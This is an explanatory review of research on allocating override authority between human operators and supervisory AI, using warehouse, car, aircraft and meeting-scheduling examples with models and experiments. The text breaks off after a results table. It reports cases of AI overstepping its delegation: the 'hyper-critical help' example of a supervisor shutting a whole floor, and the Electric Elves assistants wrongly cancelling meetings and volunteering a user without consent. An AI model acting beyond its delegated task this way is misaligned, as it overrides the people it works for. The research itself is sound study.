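# Who should decide when a supervisory AI takes control of subordinate machines

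## What it means to take control of a subordinate machine

Warehouse robots, driverless taxis, drones and industrial controllers run themselves most of the time. A second program often monitors them for trouble, such as a failed sensor or two vehicles heading for the same spot. That program is a supervisor if it can also override the machines, which means replacing a machine's own command with another party's. An order to stop counts as an override. A subordinate machine is a robot, vehicle or controller that normally runs itself but that another party can override. The operators are the humans responsible for the machines while they run.

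Operators and the supervisor may both be able to intervene, so someone has to settle which of them decides. Allocation authority is the right to decide who controls which machine at a given moment. A designer can give it to the operators or the supervisor, or divide it between them. The choice matters most when a machine is about to hurt someone and there is little time to consult anybody.

In an example warehouse, 40 mobile robots carry shelves to packing stations. One AI supervisor receives the position and sensor readings of every robot. Two human operators work at screens, each responsible for 20 robots. Many papers call the human in charge the "supervisor", but here that person is an operator. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes a similar but smaller system, in which a laptop program called the interface agent sits between a human and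 two mobile robots.

### The decisions inside a takeover

Taking control of a subordinate machine involves several decisions. Someone must judge whether and when a robot's behaviour calls for an override. Someone must also choose which machine to override. If two robots are about to collide, stopping either one may prevent the crash, but stopping the wrong one may block the main aisle. After the override, the robot could be steered by an operator with a joystick, by the supervisor along a path of its own, or by the robot itself at a lower speed, and someone must decide which. Someone also needs the right to hand control back once the problem has passed.

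A designer can split these among different parties. The supervisor might choose which robot to take over and when, an operator might drive it out of the aisle by hand, and only a technician on the floor might be allowed to restart it. The split can also be less clear in practice than in the design. Goodrich and colleagues gave their operator a list of robots that needed attention, and planned for the interface agent to rank it by priority. The ranking hardly matters with two robots, but with 40, an operator who always works from the top of the list leaves most of the choice of machine to the program that sorts it.

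A supervisor can make two kinds of error in deciding whether and when to override. A false takeover is an override of a party that was doing the right thing. A missed takeover is a needed override that comes too late or not at all. A supervisor that acts on weak evidence will miss fewer emergencies but interrupt more healthy robots, and requiring stronger evidence has the opposite effect. More elaborate schemes, which researchers call transfer-of-control strategies, pass a decision from one party to another in a planned order.

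A takeover can also cause trouble if the parties disagree about who is in control afterwards. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2011) describes this problem in highly automated cars. If the driver believes the car is steering while the car's software registers the driver as steering, nobody steers enough, and the result is a control deficit. If both act as though they had control, their commands add up or clash, which is one form of conflict for control. In the warehouse, a deficit might begin when a supervisor halts a robot, releases it to an operator and posts a notice that the operator never sees. Flemisch and colleagues argue that it makes a big difference whether a party drops control silently or asks the other to take over in time.

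They also separate the authority to control from the authority to change who controls. An operator can have one without the other. For example, she might drive a robot by joystick because the supervisor assigned it to her, but have no way to give it back.

### Four designs

Four designs cover the main ways of dividing these decisions between operators and supervisor.

| Design | Who decides whether, when and which machine | Who steers afterwards | Who can hand control back |
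|---|---|---|---|
| Operator allocation: the operator allocates | Operator | Whoever the operator chooses | Operator |
| Operator approval: the supervisor proposes and the operator approves | Supervisor proposes, operator has the last word | Whoever the approved proposal names | Operator |
| Reclaimable override: the supervisor acts and the operator can reclaim | Supervisor | Supervisor, until an operator reclaims | Operator or supervisor |
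| Binding override: the supervisor acts and nobody can reclaim at the time | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor alone |

To reclaim is to take control back from whoever has just used an override. A single example shows how all four differ. Suppose a robot drifts out of its lane at 1.5 metres per second towards a person six metres away, whom it will reach in four seconds. It needs about half a metre to brake, so a stop command can prevent a collision only in the first three and a half seconds or so. Suppose the supervisor detects the drift after half a second.

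Under operator allocation, the operator has to notice one robot among her 20, find it on the screen and press stop in time. The supervisor may sound an alarm to show her where to look, but it cannot stop the robot. If she is busy with a jam at the other end of the building, the robot reaches the person. Under operator approval, she doesn't have to search for the robot, because a prompt identifies it and proposes a stop. She has about three seconds to read the prompt and agree, and the robot keeps moving if she doesn't answer.

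With a reclaimable override, the robot halts nearly five metres short of the person, and the operator learns of it afterwards. A binding override stops the robot at the same place, so the two work equally well up to that point if the supervisor has judged the emergency correctly.

Whether an operator can reclaim control matters most when the supervisor is wrong. Suppose the supervisory program stops a robot because it mistakes a coat on a hook for a person. An operator who can reclaim control looks at the video and sends the robot on its way. If she can't, the robot stands in front of the packing station until the program stops making the mistake, and other robots queue behind it. But an operator who has seen ten coats that morning may also send the robot on when the eleventh alarm is a real person. A binding override, which she can't reverse at the time, prevents that mistake but also keeps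 her from correcting the supervisor's mistakes. Engineers can still rewrite the program the next day.

Flemisch and colleagues faced this choice in HAVEit, a European Union project on automated vehicles. Their general rule is that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. When an emergency is too fast for the driver to react, or the driver is asleep, the rule suggests taking away the driver's authority. In HAVEit, the automation did take over in such an emergency, but the driver kept the right to take control back. The designers knowingly accepted this inconsistency because the law required that a driver can always override the automation. The driver kept that right because of legal liability, not because of evidence that drivers use it well.

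### Who may change a machine's autonomy

Research on these arrangements goes under many names. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, lists function allocation, supervisory control, adaptive automation, dynamic task allocation, adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction among the approaches to closer cooperation between humans and machines. The terms overlap much in meaning, and papers use them inconsistently.

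Adjustable autonomy is a design in which the share of decisions a machine makes for itself can change during operation. Goodrich and colleagues arrived at it by considering what happens when an operator neglects a robot. A robot under joystick control can do well while its operator attends to it, but it fails soon after she turns away. A fully autonomous robot's peak performance is lower, but it performs about the same whether or not anyone is watching. A person operating several robots therefore has reason to adjust each one's autonomy as her attention shifts.

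Their system had five levels of autonomy, ranging from full manual control to full machine control. At the highest level, the robot wandered and mapped its surroundings without human input. At the second, the human could mark regions to seek or avoid, though this level was still at an early design stage. At the third, the human set waypoints, and at the fourth, the human drove the robot by joystick through a safety layer. The last level was dormant.

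Only the human could select the level, which Goodrich and colleagues call "meta-level control". Yet the robot kept some authority within each level, even under the joystick. Its software treated the joystick input as a desired direction, weighed it against the risk of collision, and kept the robot from driving into an obstacle unless the operator kept pushing long enough. This is a small reclaimable override near the manual end of the scale, in which the robot overrides the human and the human can reclaim control. The paper describes a prototype and outlines planned experiments, so it is good evidence that engineers can build such a division of authority, but it provides no evidence that this division works better than the alternatives.

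Goodrich and colleagues thought a machine could also change a robot's level of autonomy. An interface agent could estimate the operator's workload and change the level whenever the estimate left a set range. This would be mixed-initiative control, in which either the human or the machine may start a change of control.

Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, classify designs by who may change the robots' level of autonomy. They use "adaptive autonomy" if only the robots may change it, "adjustable autonomy" (a narrower sense than the usual one) if only the human may, and "mixed initiative" if both may. In the adaptive version of their simulated search for missing people, some of the robots switched to a close search whenever the human confirmed that an object belonged to a missing person. The human had no power to order this switch, so the party whose input triggers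 a change of control need not have any authority over it.

Automation that is simply on or off raises the same issue. In operator-invoked automation, which the literature calls "adaptable", the human switches it on and off. In system-invoked automation, which the literature calls "adaptive", the system does. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three kinds of trigger for the system-invoked sort:

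- a critical event, such as a robot leaving its lane;
- a measurement of the operator, such as heart rate, pupil size or slipping performance;
- a model that estimates or predicts when the operator will have too much to do.

Critical events are the easiest to implement, since nobody has to wire up the operator, but they reflect her workload only indirectly.

Inagaki also explains why people disagree about who should do the switching. William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids, argued that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it. A person with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the job without one. The drifting robot is an example of this problem. The opposing concern is reliability. A program with the authority to switch itself on can do so wrongly, so operators may have to watch the program as well as the robots, which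 adds to the workload the aid was meant to reduce.

### The ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of autonomy in 1978. In the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. From level 7 up, it acts without asking. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

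Inagaki uses the scale to identify who has final authority. The human keeps it up to level 5. From level 6 upwards, a design breaks the principle, common in aviation research, that the human must have final authority. Operator approval in the warehouse is level 5. If the prompt changed to "stopping this robot in one second unless you object", the design would move to level 6. The robot would then stop even if the operator was looking elsewhere, so nobody would get hurt because the operator missed the prompt.

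Above that the scale becomes less helpful. A reclaimable override and a binding override can both sit at level 7, because in both the supervisor acts and then informs the operator. The steps rank how much say the operator has beforehand and how much she learns afterwards, but not whether she can undo the action. A single number also hides differences between tasks. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that each of four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) should have its own level. A warehouse could easily combine fully automatic detection with human approval of every stop.

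The objection most relevant to allocation authority is that a level does not specify who may change it. Two warehouses might both run at level 5 on a quiet morning. In one, only an operator can raise the level to 7, while in the other, the supervisor raises it whenever approvals come in slowly. The level is the same but different parties are in charge, which becomes apparent only when the floor gets busy. Sheridan himself came to distinguish level from allocation authority. In *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (2011), he set out to sharpen the distinctions between the concepts in that title. According to EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, David Kaber noted in a review of the field another objection from critics, that levels "do not identify responsibility for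 system outcomes".

### Machines that widen or narrow their own task

So far the human or the supervisor has set how much freedom a machine gets, but a machine can also change this by doing more or less than it was asked. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) presents a theory of this. A client delegates a task, which consists of an action and its intended result, to a contractor. In closed delegation, the client specifies every step. In open delegation, the client names a result or outlines an action, and the contractor works out the rest.

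Operators can let a supervisory AI stop a robot without asking them first. They can fix the condition in advance, as in "if a person is within two metres, stop the robot", or leave it to the supervisor, as in "stop the robot if you need to". With the second instruction, they also hand over the judgement of what counts as an emergency, perhaps without noticing. Even the fixed condition leaves some discretion, since the supervisor still has to establish that the shape in the camera image is a person.

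Delegating an action does not settle who checks that it worked. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the client, the contractor itself, a third party, or nobody. In their account, a contractor gains autonomy as the task becomes less specific, the client does less of the checking, and the contractor makes more of the decisions.

They then grade how closely the contractor sticks to the request. Suppose the operators have told the supervisor to stop any robot that gets too close to a person. Literal help is to stop that robot. Overhelp is to stop it and slow its neighbours as well. In critical help, the supervisor gets the result by other means, such as steering the robot into an empty aisle. In critical overhelp, it steers the robot away and also slows the neighbours. Hyper-critical help departs furthest from the request, because the contractor drops all or part of the delegated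 task to serve an interest that the client had not considered. An example is a supervisor that is supposed to keep orders moving but shuts the whole floor because a smoke sensor looks faulty.

Falcone and Castelfranchi think most of the resulting conflicts end quickly, because the contractor means to help and the client usually expects some initiative. They deliberately leave out machines with goals of their own, so the theory covers only disagreements between parties that are trying to cooperate. Some of these disagreements are still serious. The contractor may be wrong about what its action will achieve, or may upset a plan it knows only in part. For example, the aisle may be empty because an operator has just cleared it for a repair crew. The contractor may also have had no right to change the task. An operator can object to a supervisor that rerouted a robot without permission even if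 the new route was safer. Conflicts of this kind are hardest to settle in organisations, where people's roles determine who may change a plan.

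## Mathematical models of when a machine should take over

A supervisor will sometimes be wrong if it acts without asking, and will sometimes get no answer if it asks first. Which approach does more harm depends on a few quantities, such as how well the supervisor recognises danger and how often people respond to a warning. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares the two approaches for a car whose computer can either warn the driver or act by itself. The same calculations apply to the warehouse, where a supervisor that detects a drifting robot can prompt the operator or stop the robot.

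### Warning compared with acting

In one of their two cases, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. The computer first judges whether the traffic situation is dangerous. If it finds danger, it checks whether the driver is already braking, and it intervenes only if it detects no braking. It can get both judgements wrong, so the model needs these probabilities:

- *d*: the computer recognises a real danger;
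- *r*: the computer recognises that the driver is doing nothing;
- *f*: the computer finds danger where there is none;
- *w*: the driver brakes in time after a warning.

A warning prevents the accident if the computer recognises both the danger and the driver's inaction, and the driver then responds. The probability of this is *d* × *r* × *w*. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to respond, so it prevents the accident with probability *d* × *r*. Since *w* is at most 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning. This holds even for a poor detector, because a computer that misses a danger doesn't warn about it either.

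In a safe situation, where the driver is right not to brake, the computer intervenes with probability *f* × *r*. This is the probability of a false warning if the computer only warns, and of a false takeover if it brakes. Replacing warnings with automatic braking therefore leaves the number of false interventions unchanged but makes each one more harmful, because false emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, whereas a false warning annoys the driver. The computer may also fail to detect that the driver is already braking in a real emergency, but this is rare because a car can easily register its own brakes.

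Inagaki and Sheridan compare these harms without giving them numerical weights. An example with hypothetical numbers shows why the weights matter. Suppose the warehouse supervisor makes 100,000 checks while the operator isn't pressing stop, and a robot is about to hit someone in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The supervisor recognises danger with probability 0.95 and inaction with probability 0.98. The operator responds to a warning with probability 0.7, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.01.

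| Result of 100,000 checks | Supervisor warns | Supervisor acts |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents prevented, out of 100 | 65.2 | 93.1 |
| False interventions | 979 false warnings | 979 false takeovers |

Acting prevents 93.1% of the accidents and warning 65.2%. The price of preventing 28 more accidents is 979 false takeovers in place of 979 false warnings. Acting therefore pays only if a false takeover costs, beyond a false warning, less than about 1/35 of an accident. In general, if *p* is the share of checks that are truly dangerous, the threshold is

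*p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* / *f* × (1 − *w*).

The probability of recognising inaction drops out, because it scales the benefit and the harm equally.

Stopping a robot for a minute does far less than 1/35 as much harm as a serious injury, so on these numbers the warehouse supervisor should act. On a motorway the choice is closer. If more than one false braking in 35 led to an equally serious rear-end collision, automatic braking would do more harm than good. The threshold is also sensitive to its inputs. It falls to about 1/350 if only 1 check in 10,000 is dangerous, and rises to more than a quarter if better sensors cut the false-alarm probability to 0.001.

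Some of these inputs also affect each other. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. In the warehouse, a supervisor that can stop the drifting robot itself could watch for most of the four seconds before a collision, while one that has to prompt the operator needs to do so almost at once, on weaker evidence. Acting therefore has a further advantage, which a comparison leaves out if it gives both designs the same false-alarm rate.

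The rate at which operators respond to warnings is also hard to estimate. In the example, only about one alarm in twelve is real, and an operator who has learned this may respond to fewer than 70% of them. The rate also has to apply to people who have already failed to act. A driver who misses the brake lights ahead because she is looking at her phone may well miss the warning too, so a rate measured with alert drivers would be too high. If the true rate is 0.3, the threshold rises from 1/35 to about 1/15, which favours acting.

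### When the human is about to do the wrong thing

In the other case, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer first watches the driver for signs such as frequent glances at the side mirror, and checks the traffic once it infers that she is about to change lanes. It can then warn her or resist her steering. Hard protection is a binding override because it ignores her steering for a while and she cannot bypass it. Soft protection makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer, and she can regain control by pushing harder.

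Let *a* be the probability that the computer recognises an intended lane change, and *s* the probability that the driver gives up the manoeuvre when she feels the wheel stiffen. If the lane change is dangerous, hard protection prevents the accident with probability *a* × *d*, soft protection with probability *a* × *d* × *s*, and a warning with probability *a* × *d* × *w*, where *w* is now the probability that she gives up after a warning. Hard protection is therefore at least as likely to prevent the accident as the other two. If the lane change is safe, all three designs intervene wrongly with the same probability, *a* × *f*. The driver can ignore a false warning or push through a stiff wheel, but hard protection stops her from changing lanes.

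Soft protection relies on drivers pushing through more often when the computer is wrong than when it is right. Suppose, again only for illustration, that they push through 20% of correct interventions and 90% of wrong ones, that *a* is 0.98 and that 1 intended lane change in 1,000 is dangerous. With *d* and *f* as before, in 100,000 lane changes hard protection prevents 93 accidents and soft protection prevents 74, but soft protection lets drivers complete 881 of the 979 safe lane changes that the computer wrongly resists. Soft protection is therefore better only if losing a safe lane change is more than about 1/47 as bad as an accident. Usually the driver loses only a few seconds, but the harm is far greater if the driver was swerving round an obstacle. The right to reclaim control is therefore most valuable where a wrong override is dangerous.

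Another reason Inagaki and Sheridan suggest soft protection is that drivers in simulator tests did not fully accept hard protection. They conclude that machine-initiated takeovers are indispensable for avoiding accidents of both types. They also note that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. If that means a human must always be in control, the convention prohibits the design that prevents the most accidents.

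All these formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the computer's errors about the traffic and about the driver are independent. For accident prevention, this assumption matters little. With success rates of 0.95 and 0.98, the computer gets both right between 93% and 95% of the time, however the errors are related. The assumption matters much more when a false intervention requires two errors at once. Suppose the driver doesn't intend to change lanes and the next lane is clear. The computer intervenes only if it misreads both her intention and the traffic. If these errors have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, independence gives 1 false intervention in 2,000 such situations. But if a single fault, such as a failing processor, causes both errors, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Inagaki and Sheridan call this kind of failure negligible, and they say that this judgement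 assumes independence.

### A take-off in which the best choice changes

The case for acting can change within seconds. Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The pilot should abort the take-off if the aircraft is below a critical speed, called V1, and otherwise continue, climb and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but she has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop the aircraft if she aborts.

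In 2000, Inagaki published a probability model of when a machine should take over from a pilot. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce symptoms like those of a failed engine. She may also hesitate because she can't tell whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions cause losses that vary with the situation. By comparing the expected losses after an alert, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the machine should always have authority.

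Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation. This is partly because early in the run there is plenty of runway left to stop on, even if the pilot spends a second questioning the alert. Near V1, the same delay can cause the aircraft to stop beyond the end of the runway.

With a design based on this result, nobody has to allocate authority during the emergency. Engineers can set in advance the speed at which authority passes to the computer, and the aircraft measures its own speed. This works because a single measurable quantity, speed, accounts for most of what changes. A warehouse has no equivalent, although the time left before a collision might come close.

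Inagaki also proved that pilots could keep authority at all times only if the display were changed to support the decision directly. The message "Engine failure" means "abort" below V1 and "continue" above it, and pilots sometimes get this wrong, so he proposed that the display show "Go" or "Abort". In experiments published in 1999, he and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could switch between pilot and computer.

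The best arrangement also depends on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki and two colleagues used a computer simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant to compare levels 5, 6 and 7 on the ten-level scale. Level 6, where the computer goes ahead unless the operator vetoes its plan, had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator, was best for mental workload.

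### Passing a decision back and forth

When there are minutes rather than seconds to decide, a supervisor can ask a human, wait, and then take the decision back. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) presents a theory of such sequences, developed after a simpler method went wrong in the researchers' own office. Their Electric Elves project gave members of a research group at the University of Southern California software assistants, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered their users for presentations. These assistants managed diaries rather than robots, but they held allocation authority because each one decided when to leave a choice to its user and when to make it alone.

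At first, each Friday learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to pass on. When it passed one on, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in meeting rooms while it waited. The researchers then added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. Several errors followed:

- One Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
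- Another wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

After five minutes without an answer, the program decided by itself, whether it was about to postpone a chat or cancel a meeting with the director. Scerri and colleagues replaced this rule with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of handovers and delays that the program plans in advance. They write *H* for giving the decision to the human, *A* for the program deciding by itself, and *D* for an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. *H*(5)*A* means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, and then deciding without her if she hasn't answered.

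To compare sequences, the program needs to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, the probability that the human replies by time *t*, the cost of waiting until *t*, and the price and effect of buying time. For "ask, wait until *T*, then decide", the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) [*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *N*(*T*) [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)].

Here *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the expected quality of the human's and the program's decisions, *W*(*t*) is the cost of waiting until *t*, *P*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at *t*, and *N*(*T*) is the probability of no reply by *T*. The integral covers cases where the human replies in time, and the other term covers cases where she doesn't.

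In an illustrative example, a warehouse robot has stopped in front of an unknown object in the main aisle, and either the operator or the supervisor must decide whether it should drive round. The operator's decision is worth 10 points on average and the supervisor's is worth 6. The operator takes five minutes on average to reply, and her chance of replying in the next minute is the same however long she has already taken. A queue builds up behind the robot, so the loss from waiting grows faster over time. After *t* minutes, the total loss is 0.08*t*² points, or 2 points after five minutes and 8 after ten.

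If the supervisor decides at once, it scores 6 points. If it asks the operator and waits however long she takes, the better decision earns 10 points but the wait loses 4 on average, so it again scores 6. If it asks, waits up to five minutes and then decides, it scores about 7.5. The operator has a 63% chance of replying within that time, and the supervisor avoids the longest waits, which lose the most points.

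Five minutes is the best limit here. The supervisor should wait as long as the expected gain from another minute exceeds the loss from delay. The chance of a reply is about 0.2 per minute and the operator's decision is worth 4 points more, so waiting gains about 0.8 points per minute. At five minutes, the loss from delay is also growing by 0.8 points per minute, and it grows faster after that.

Suppose the supervisor can send the queue through a side aisle, so that the penalty for waiting starts to build up again from the beginning. If the operator hasn't replied after five minutes, the supervisor can divert the queue and give her another five. In Scerri and colleagues' notation, this sequence is *H*(5)*DH*(5)*A*. The diversion is worthwhile if it subtracts less than about 1.5 points from the score. If it subtracts 0.5, the whole sequence scores about 7.8.

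Scerri and colleagues prove that no sequence is best in every situation. If the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from waiting doesn't accelerate, a program that has handed over a decision should never take it back, because it has no more reason to do so later than at the start. In a version where the harm does accelerate, they also find that gaining extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the extra time brings no answer if that chance is very low and isn't needed if it is very high.

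Electric Elves users replied within an estimated five minutes on average at their workstations and an estimated hour on a handheld device. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model's value was 14.8 for deciding at once, 41.9 for asking and then taking the decision back, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding at once. A fixed rule about who decides would therefore have been wrong for some meetings.

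The researchers turned the model into a planning program that picked the best next step based on the user's location, the time and the state of the meeting. Over seven months in 2000, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays on their own. After the change, the assistants didn't repeat any of the serious errors. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from about ten people in the group that built the system, with no comparison group. The old method also ran first, so the researchers had already learned from its errors when they chose the new costs.

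Users could also restrict what their assistants were allowed to do. Some users forbade any rescheduling to lunchtime, and a user could forbid the program to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. With such rules, the user decides beforehand which decisions the program may never take from her. Ten of these rules, tested together, eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the planning model but still left the program many choices.

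Some users also changed their behaviour, preferring to arrive a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues later wrote in *Electric Elves* (2008) that they had designed the project to study teamwork among programs and had not expected adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms to become research problems.

### How authority affects attention

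The warehouse example gave the operator's decision a fixed value of 10 points, as if her knowledge didn't depend on the arrangement. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model in which people must work to acquire knowledge. An organisation gives the final decision either to an employee or to an AI. The AI discovers which option is best for the organisation with probability *E*. The employee discovers the value of the options with probability *e*, which she can raise by putting in more effort. The party without authority can still make a recommendation, which the other follows if it has discovered nothing itself.

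The employee's favourite option is worth *b* to her, and the organisation's favourite is worth β*b* to her, where β lies between 0 and 1. The marginal value to her of a higher chance of discovering the options is (1 − *E*β)*b* if she has authority and (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI has it. The second value is never larger and usually smaller, because with authority she can choose the option she prefers even when the AI has also found an answer, whereas without it her knowledge helps only when the AI has found nothing.

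Suppose *E* is 0.8, β is 0.5 and *b* is 1. With the paper's simplest cost of effort, the employee discovers the options 60% of the time if she has authority and 20% of the time if she doesn't. Athey and colleagues describe the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

This can make a more reliable AI worse for the organisation. Suppose the employee's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the organisation as the organisation's own favourite. In the same simple version of the model, an AI with authority must be at least 89% reliable for the organisation to do better than it would with no AI. Below that point, the organisation loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might sensibly limit its AI's reliability. If the employee keeps authority, it might also choose an AI whose recommendations she dislikes,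 so that she works harder to avoid needing them.

How far this applies to emergencies depends on β, which is 1 if the operator and the organisation want exactly the same outcome. The two expressions are then identical, and taking authority away from her has no effect on her effort. A more reliable supervisor still makes her less attentive under either arrangement. Nobody in the warehouse wants a collision, so the loss of authority should matter less for emergency stops than for hiring, one of the paper's examples. It could matter more for routine overrides, for instance if the organisation wants orders to move quickly and the operator would rather keep an aisle clear. The argument is theoretical, and Athey and colleagues do not measure how much effort people withdraw.

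### When one error makes the next more likely

The 100,000 warehouse checks counted each danger separately, but errors by AI agents can come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and that edit can make its next diagnosis wrong too. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models when a human should take over a project from such an agent and when to hand it back. It uses a Hawkes process, in which each incident raises the rate of further incidents, with an effect that fades over time.

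The first test was whether past errors help predict later ones. In records of coding agents, a model that used earlier incidents predicted the timing and type of errors better than one that did not. This is modest support for the idea that errors cluster, because the test covered only 78 sessions with 52 incidents in total, and the error labels were provisional.

The control model has two modes. In one, a human directs the work with AI assistance, which costs more but lets the human check the AI's output and make incidents less likely to trigger others. In the other, the AI works alone. A program learned by trial and error in simulation when to switch modes and how much the human should check, much like the learned managers that assign control in some human-robot trials. Its score rises with project quality and falls with operating costs, checking, instability and handovers. All the scores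 are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Start under AI control | Start under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned switching, with memory of when incidents happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI in control throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Human in control throughout | – | −96.0 |

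Switching control with a memory of incidents worked better than either fixed arrangement. Without that memory, a project that started under human control did worse with switching than if the human had stayed in charge. A flexible arrangement can therefore be worse than a fixed one if it switches based on poor information.

The optimal share of human control varied widely with the model's parameters. For projects that started under AI control, the human was in charge 46.4% of the time in the standard version. That share fell to 0.9% when each incident had half the usual effect on later ones, and rose to 73.6% when it had 1.5 times the usual effect. The fixed cost of human operation mattered about as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard value cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7% and raised the average number of incidents from 5.1 to 6.2. The policy with more incidents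 was still the best the program found at the higher cost, so the optimal policy is not necessarily the safest.

Yan and colleagues ran only synthetic tests and assumed the benefit of human checking. They also assumed that the controller sees each incident at once. If detection were delayed, errors could build up before anyone took over, which they think may favour longer periods of human supervision. The controller sets only how likely a switch is at each moment, and even at the highest setting the average wait is a quarter of a time unit in a run of eight. They say that critical incidents may require an immediate override outside the model. Either a person or a supervisory AI could apply the model's switching rule.

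### What the models leave out

None of these models covers how to choose which machine to override. An operator in the warehouse is responsible for 20 robots, and if the supervisor prompts her about five of them at once, she is less likely to answer any one prompt in time. In the models, that likelihood depends on factors such as her location or the available time, but not on how many other prompts she has. A supervisor with many robots would have to ration its prompts, and the value of asking about one robot would depend on the state of all the others.

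The models also oversimplify the takeover itself. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them. Yan and colleagues penalize each handover, but control always passes completely from one party to the other. In these models, neither party drops control without the other noticing, so the control deficit that Flemisch and colleagues describe can't occur. If a model included it, every transfer would add a small risk, and sequences with many transfers, such as *H*(5)*DH*(5)*A*, would look less attractive.

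The inputs are also hard to measure. In 100,000 warehouse checks, engineers have 99,900 safe cases for estimating the false-alarm rate but only 100 dangerous ones for estimating the detection rate. The operator's response to a warning is even harder to measure, because the relevant cases are those in which she has already missed a real danger. Engineers can't put people in front of moving robots to collect more of these cases, so they have to rely on simulators and laboratory tasks.

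## Laboratory experiments on who switches control

Laboratory experiments can measure how people behave when they switch automation on and off themselves and when a program does it, which the models had to assume. Most of the tasks are computer simulations, many of the participants are students, a late switch injures no one, and no participant oversees a fleet of robots. But an experimenter can give similar people the same task, change who decides when the automation takes over, and measure the difference.

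### Separating choice from timing

Suppose one group of warehouse operators can press a button to get help with a robot, while a program decides when a second group gets help. If the second group does better, the program may have picked better moments or given more help in total, or the operators may have benefited from having one fewer decision to make.

Yoking removes some of these explanations. The experimenter pairs up the participants and lets one of each pair decide when the automation switches on. The computer records her switches and replays them to her partner, who has no control over them. Both get the same amount of help at the same points in the session, so neither the amount nor the pattern of switching can explain a difference between them. The comparison should still favour the first person, because the help arrives when she wants it, which may be a bad moment for her partner.

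In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues report two NASA-funded experiments that used this design. Each began with 40 students, but the researchers dropped four who couldn't manage the tasks, leaving 36. The work resembled a pilot's. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, switched pumps to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched an automated monitoring system for failures. Only the joystick task could switch to automatic. Each person worked for three 15-minute periods and then rated the workload on a standard questionnaire.

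In the first experiment, half of the participants controlled the switching through their brain activity, recorded by electroencephalogram (EEG). A program used the EEG to estimate each person's engagement every two seconds, and it switched the joystick task between manual and automatic control to bring engagement back towards that person's usual level. In the second experiment, half of the participants pressed the space bar whenever they wanted the joystick task automated, and each press automated it for ten seconds. In both experiments, each of the remaining participants received the switching schedule produced by a partner.

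| Average result | Own EEG | Another person's EEG | Own button | Another person's button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 100 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Fuel-tank error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Joystick error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| System failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

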